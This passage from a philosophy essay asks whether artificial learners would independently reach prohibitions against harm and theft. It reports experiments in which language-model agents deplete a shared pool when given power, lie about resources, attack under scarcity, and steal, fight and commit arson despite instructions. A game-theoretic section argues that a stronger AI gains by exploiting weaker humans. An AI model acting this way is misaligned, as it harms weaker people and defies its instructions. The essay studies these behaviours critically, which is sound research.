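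Mackie would deny that the universal approval is a perception of objective value. Street can explain it by the advantages of favouring insiders, and she can also call it a mistake. She describes an antirealist view in which someone's judgment about outsiders is mistaken if he would give it up after testing it against all his other judgments. Many slave owners' judgments might have failed this test, for example because the owners also thought it wrong to punish people who had done nothing. But an owner whose values were all consistent with slavery would not be mistaken by his own standard, although other people could still condemn him by theirs.

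Sterelny and Fraser could attribute the norm to some people's power over others, as they do with some exploitative norms. Slaves work among their owners but have little reason to cooperate except fear, so the arrangement is not fair enough to give almost everyone a stake in it. This reply assumes that slaves count as members of the group. If only free people count, slavery might meet that standard. The problem is worse for raids on people the raiders never expect to cooperate with. A strong group may gain more by robbing a weak one than by trading with it, and Sterelny and Fraser describe the relevant norms as those that promote stable cooperation "within the group".

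Railton's view gives the clearest answer. It counts everyone affected equally, including the slaves, so the norm would be wrong even if every society accepted it. He doesn't derive this from agreement among societies, since in this example they all agree that outsiders count for less. He has to rely on the claim that impartiality is part of moral thinking, and someone who accepted the norm could reject that claim.

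### Common ground without truth

The convergence argument treats agreement as evidence of a moral truth, but antirealists can still use agreement as a starting point for settling disputes. If the elders of two herding groups both condemn unprovoked killing, they don't need a theory of moral facts to discuss whether last month's raid was justified. Railton similarly says that people with very different theories of morality can accept much of his account of moral criticism.

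Mackie also thought that society and individuals need morality to flourish, even without objective values. Anyone who agrees with him has a good practical reason to keep a prohibition that nearly everyone already accepts, because it is easier to maintain than one that most people would have to learn to accept.

Common ground of this kind extends only as far as the agreement behind it. Two slave-owning cities could use their shared norms to negotiate a treaty to make peace and return each other's runaway slaves. An antirealist who objected to the treaty would have to appeal to something else the owners valued, or to what the slaves would have agreed to if asked.

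## Whether an artificial learner would reach the same norms

According to premise 5, a very different kind of learner would also reach the core prohibitions if it had enough varied interaction. This matters for value learning, in which an artificial system acquires its values from experience or data instead of from an explicit list. If the premise is true, designers could let a system deal with many different people and expect it to learn on its own that it shouldn't attack them or take their things.

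The evidence comes from two kinds of system. A reinforcement learner typically starts with no knowledge and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. A language model learns to predict huge amounts of human text, including text about hitting and stealing, before it interacts with anyone.

### From predicting people to respecting them

The philosopher Peter Railton makes the case for machines that learn ethics as children do. In his view, children learn right and wrong with the same general abilities that they use to learn about the physical world. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that artificial systems could do likewise. His argument has roughly four steps:

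1. A system that works among people has to predict what they will do. For this it needs a model of what they want and believe. The model must represent their goals as theirs, because a system that assumed everyone shared its own goals would often guess wrong.
2. The system also has to learn from others. It can't check that people are reliable before relying on anyone, just as an infant can't test her eyes without using them. It therefore has to trust people by default and become more selective when they mislead it.
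3. People keep sharing knowledge and help only if enough others do the same. A system that wants to go on learning should therefore start by cooperating and return the cooperation it receives.
4. A system that has got this far can recognize what harms people, and it has reasons to take that into account.

Railton illustrates the third step by comparing self-driving cars that share their driving data with cars that each use their data to get ahead of the others. The cars that share data would learn to drive safely in many more situations.

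None of these steps requires human emotions. Railton points out that a program could find a good English translation for a nostalgic line of French poetry without feeling nostalgic. Governments and companies also make commitments and follow norms, although they have no feelings. If he is right, sensitivity to harm could be so closely tied to general intelligence that removing it from a system would make the system less capable.

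As evidence for this tie, Railton cites research finding that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention and impulse control, and to be bad at foreseeing harm to themselves and others. But this doesn't show that indifference to other people makes anyone less intelligent. Poor impulse control could cause both their recklessness and some of their cruelty, and an artificial system could be indifferent to people without being impulsive. Railton also acknowledges that manipulative people can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from being able to build one. That is true, but a system that joins an existing community could exploit it without being able to build one.

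Railton also has some evidence that people's moral judgments depend on their models of other people. He polled his students about trolley problems like those Mikhail used. Most said they would trust a roommate less if he had pushed a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but not if he had pulled a switch that sent it towards one worker. Most also thought it wrong to beckon a man onto the track, which involves no pushing. Railton's explanation is that we ask what kind of person would do such a thing. If so, a system that learned to predict people might learn to make these distinctions too. But these were informal classroom polls, as he says, and the students may have trusted the roommate less because they already thought he had done wrong.

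The main objection is that a learner could model a victim's interests without caring about them. A swindler who targets lonely pensioners needs an excellent model of what they hope for and fear. Prison inmates with more psychopathic traits drew Turiel's distinction about as well as other inmates, so people can apparently know the difference without caring much about it. Railton's own account allows for this gap, since he says that an artificial system can do without human empathy if it is good at modelling others and can "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals. Learning to predict people would teach the system to model their goals but not to give them intrinsic weight. Designers would have to build that in or reward the system for acting as if it gave them such weight.

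Railton mostly proposes that designers give a system curiosity and a tendency to trust and cooperate before it starts learning. The objection need not defeat this proposal. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that varied interaction would be enough.

Railton proposed in his 2022 Uehiro Lectures that humans and AI systems could cooperate under a kind of social contract. Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, objects that the parties to such a contract normally have interests and can trust one another and hold one another to account. A friend who fails to turn up on moving day betrays our trust, whereas a computer that breaks down only disappoints us. Members of the audience also argued that a system without well-being has no real interests. Railton replied that it does have interests insofar as events can advance its objectives. His reply may be enough for premise 5, since a system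 with objectives has something to gain or lose from cooperation.

Kiener's other example is more troubling for the first step. Changing a few pixels of a photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, can make a program mistake a man for a mountain. A system might similarly learn to recognize a child in distress and then fail in a case that no human would get wrong.

### When restraint pays

Railton's third step depends on cooperation being worthwhile for the system, and a simple repeated game shows when it is. Two agents each own some goods and meet repeatedly. If neither takes the other's goods, each gets 3 per round. An agent that takes the other's goods gets 5 that round, but cooperation then breaks down and it gets 1 in every later round.

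Say that an agent gives the next round a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the round after that *w*², and so on. An agent that doesn't care about the future at all has a weight of 0. If the other agent holds back until someone robs it, the two choices are worth:

- restraint: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)
- taking: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Restraint is at least as good as taking if *w* is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. With a weight of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and taking is worth 14. An agent that gives enough weight to future payoffs will leave the other's goods alone even if it gives no weight to the other's welfare.

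Now suppose one agent is so strong that it still gets 4 per round after cooperation breaks down, because the other can't defend itself. The threshold becomes (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2, which no weight below 1 can reach. With a weight of 0.9, restraint is still worth 30, but taking is now worth 41. Caring more about the future only makes taking more attractive, because the strong agent gets 4 in every later round if it takes and 3 if it shows restraint.

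Varied interaction doesn't help if the system is stronger than everyone it meets. It can deal with a thousand different people and learn each time that it gains by taking. Variety helps more if some partners are strong and the system can't tell which. If half of them would leave it with 4 after a breakdown and half with 1, it can expect 2.5 on average, so the threshold is 0.8. But a system that can tell them apart will do best by taking only from the weak ones. The better it is at modelling other agents, as Railton wants it to be, the more easily it can do this.

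Railton suggests that even superintelligent machines should see that humans are "more valuable as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", though he calls this speculation. In the game, this is true only while the machines would lose more from a breakdown in cooperation than they would gain by taking from humans.

Even between equals, an agent that holds back for these reasons has no norm against theft, because it will take the goods if it knows that this is the last round or that nobody will find out. As the hawk–dove game shows, agents can also settle on rules that don't favour owners.

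### A king at the common pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what language models do when one agent has more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. If each agent takes $15 per round, a full pool refills completely every time.

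In one variation, three agents are workers and the fourth is a boss, who sees what they have taken before making its own choice. In another, the fourth agent is a king, who also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In a third, the king also tells the others how big the pool is and can lie about it. Borah ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models:

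| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results look like those from the game with a strong agent, but here the king also loses everything when the pool collapses. If all four agents take $15 per round, the king earns $20 each time, or $240 over the whole game. If the other three take $15 each and the king takes the remaining $75, it earns $25 and then nothing. Greedy kings therefore hurt themselves as well as the others.

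Most of the models seemed able to understand this. In a separate test, all six chose the strategy with the higher long-term payoff at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet as king it emptied the pool within a round or two. Evidently, being able to work out what was good for everyone, including itself, wasn't enough to make it show restraint. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share only in the final round, which is what a purely selfish player should do.

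Borah based the design on an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker with 280 people in groups of four, in which unequal power also undermined cooperation. But those people played only once, so a human king who took everything faced no consequences in later rounds. GPT-4o came closest to the human kings, while smaller models took three to four times as much.

The six models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. They also could not talk to one another or punish a greedy king, which foragers do effectively. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that an agent with power over others will learn restraint just by dealing with them.

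### Learning a community's rules from its sanctions

Communities can discourage taking by punishing it, and a newcomer can learn what they forbid by watching whom they punish. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) mentions two earlier studies of how norms emerge among reinforcement learners. In the first, by Raphael Köster and colleagues in 2022, simulated agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. When the community also had a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents got more practice at punishing and became better at enforcing the rule against the poisonous ones. In the second, by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues in 2023, agents could see every punishment in their group and learn from it what the group disapproved of. Shared norms emerged, but the designers had given the agents a motive to punish whatever the group punished, so the agents did not have to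 discover a reason to side with the group.

A later experiment suggests that designers may often have to add such motives. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two reinforcement learners in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One received rewards only for completing its task. The other also received rewards for making outcomes predictable, for aligning its values with the other party's, and for recognizing which of them had the advantage. Only the second coordinated about as well as language models that followed the same three principles. In this one game, pursuing the task alone did not produce the norm-like behaviour.

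The newest test uses norms that no learner could know beforehand. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, with several other agents. The place has a hidden, deliberately arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or moving only on certain turns. Agents can still break the rule, but everyone sees a red cross appear on the offender. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while running its own errands. It must then complete more errands without breaking the rule once, sometimes in a place with a different layout.

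| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Better of two reinforcement learners | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The language models mainly struggled to learn the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed once it knew the rule. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because Li and colleagues used the best human performance on each of 25 rules but tested the systems on all 50.

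Of these, the reinforcement learners come closest to starting from nothing. Li and colleagues trained a new learner for each rule, for a million steps, and penalized it for every red cross it received. The learners succeeded mostly on rules about where an agent may go, and even on those they largely failed when the layout changed. They had probably learned which squares to avoid rather than a rule they could apply elsewhere.

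Language models learned mostly from their own offences, less from seeing others punished, and hardly at all from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without punishment, but revised the inference only after receiving a red cross itself. Human participants more often said they relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. A system that must break a rule before it understands it would be dangerous if the rule were about harm.

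Premise 5 would still fail even if artificial agents learned better from sanctions. Some of the hidden rules reserve certain doors or seats for agents with a particular shirt colour, and a perfect learner would pick up these segregation rules as readily as the rule about queuing in a zigzag. If it grew up among the Turkana, it would learn, as their children do, that raiding the Pokot is admirable.

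### Worlds where agents can rob and fight

In other experiments, language-model agents can hurt or rob one another, so researchers can watch for restraint that nobody programmed. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a band of hunter-gatherers who can collect plants, hunt, share food, have children, rob and fight. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who share their moral concern, and universal agents about everyone.

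Over 20 runs, universal agents survived to the end in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. When food was plentiful and agents could see each other's types, kin-focused agents survived most often, in 6 of 8 runs. When types were hidden, universal agents survived in all 4 runs and selfish agents in none. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other because they expected no help from their own kind.

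This fits the idea that agents of roughly equal power can benefit from restraint. But the agents did not discover any norms, because Zhou and colleagues told each one its moral type, and children inherited their parents' type. The simulation therefore tests which dispositions survive, not whether an agent would develop one through interaction. The numbers are also small, and in the runs with plentiful food, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones.

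*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes societies of language-model agents that harvest a shared resource and can punish members. Groups running on smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, while altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved.

Artificial agents that share when resources are plentiful can also turn to violence when they are scarce. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports on agents that could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another. They shared when energy was plentiful. When it was extremely scarce, larger models attacked in more than 80% of cases, although nobody had told them to put survival first. Smaller models did not attack. If the larger models had a norm against unprovoked harm, it should have prevented these attacks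 even under extreme scarcity.

The longest of these experiments compared different models under the same rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. The agents could work, vote and give each other credits, but they could also punch, steal and burn down buildings. Every agent's instructions prohibited theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture.

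| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rose steadily throughout | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Few | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rose rapidly until all the agents had died | 0, within four days |
| Mixture of all four | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 |

The towns had the same layout, roles and starting resources, so the differences probably come mainly from how developers trained the models. If interaction alone led agents to the core prohibitions, the towns should have become more alike over time, but they diverged within the first week. The Gemini town also shows that a group can keep all its members for a while despite constant crime. Two weeks may be too short for violence to destroy a town, but it also gave the agents little time to learn why violence is a bad idea.

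These results call for caution because Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, and they report one representative run per town, although they say repeated runs turned out similarly. Their agents had also read the prohibitions before the first day, so the experiment tested whether they would obey norms they had been given, which is easier than finding the norms for themselves.

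### Inheriting norms and rediscovering them

Nearly all the agents in these experiments are language models, so their behaviour can't show that anyone would discover the core prohibitions independently. Their training text contains laws against assault, advice to parents, reports of trials, and many stories in which the thief is the villain. To predict how such texts continue, a model has to learn what their writers condemn. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings or written principles that discourage harmful behaviour. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes the norms of such agents as, in a sense, part of a model's "statistical DNA".

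A model's answer that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it may simply repeat what millions of people have written, and if so, it adds little to the evidence. Li and colleagues therefore used arbitrary rules in their test, since a model could pass a test about hitting or stealing from memory.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent studies in which groups of language models formed shared conventions, kept cooperating and responded to institutions that punish. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a group can develop a strong preference for one convention even when its members have none individually. But agreeing on one of several equally good conventions is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than learning that people mustn't attack each other.

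Models also inherit humanity's disagreements about the scope of these norms. Their training texts include abolitionists' speeches and slave owners' defences, condemnations of revenge and praise for those who take it. Which of these a model favours depends on how often each appears and on what its developers reward. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Railton said that aligning AI can't mean giving machines our value system, because we don't have a single one. He would rather build systems that keep to what well-supported moral theories agree on. People would still have to decide which theories count, and they too learned their norms in some society.

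Inherited norms don't ensure good behaviour among agents either. In the experiment by Akkil and colleagues, the agents running on Grok attacked one another and set buildings on fire, despite explicit instructions not to.

A real test of premise 5 would need learners without this inheritance. Reinforcement learners that have never seen human text would be a cleaner starting point, because removing moral statements from the training text would not be enough. Words such as "steal" and "victim" already carry a judgment, and even a neutral history book records what people were punished for. The learners would need something to lose, such as stored energy or a body that others can damage, and many partners whose relative strength changed over time. The designers would also have to avoid rewarding them for kindness or conformity, because the result would show only that the reward worked.

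Researchers could test a trained agent for three signs of a norm. It should object when one stranger robs another, even if it has nothing to gain. It should refrain from harming or stealing from others even when they can't retaliate and nobody is watching. And it should treat agents from groups it has never met the same way. The results with arbitrary rules suggest that current reinforcement learners would struggle even to apply a simple rule in a new room, so a failure might be better evidence about their abilities than about the premise.

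The repeated game suggests that more capable learners could well learn not to attack or rob partners who are about as strong as they are, at least when they expect to meet again. They would have much less reason to spare agents who can't hit back, and almost none to give up control over them. For a system that will be stronger than the people around it, this missing protection for weaker agents matters most.
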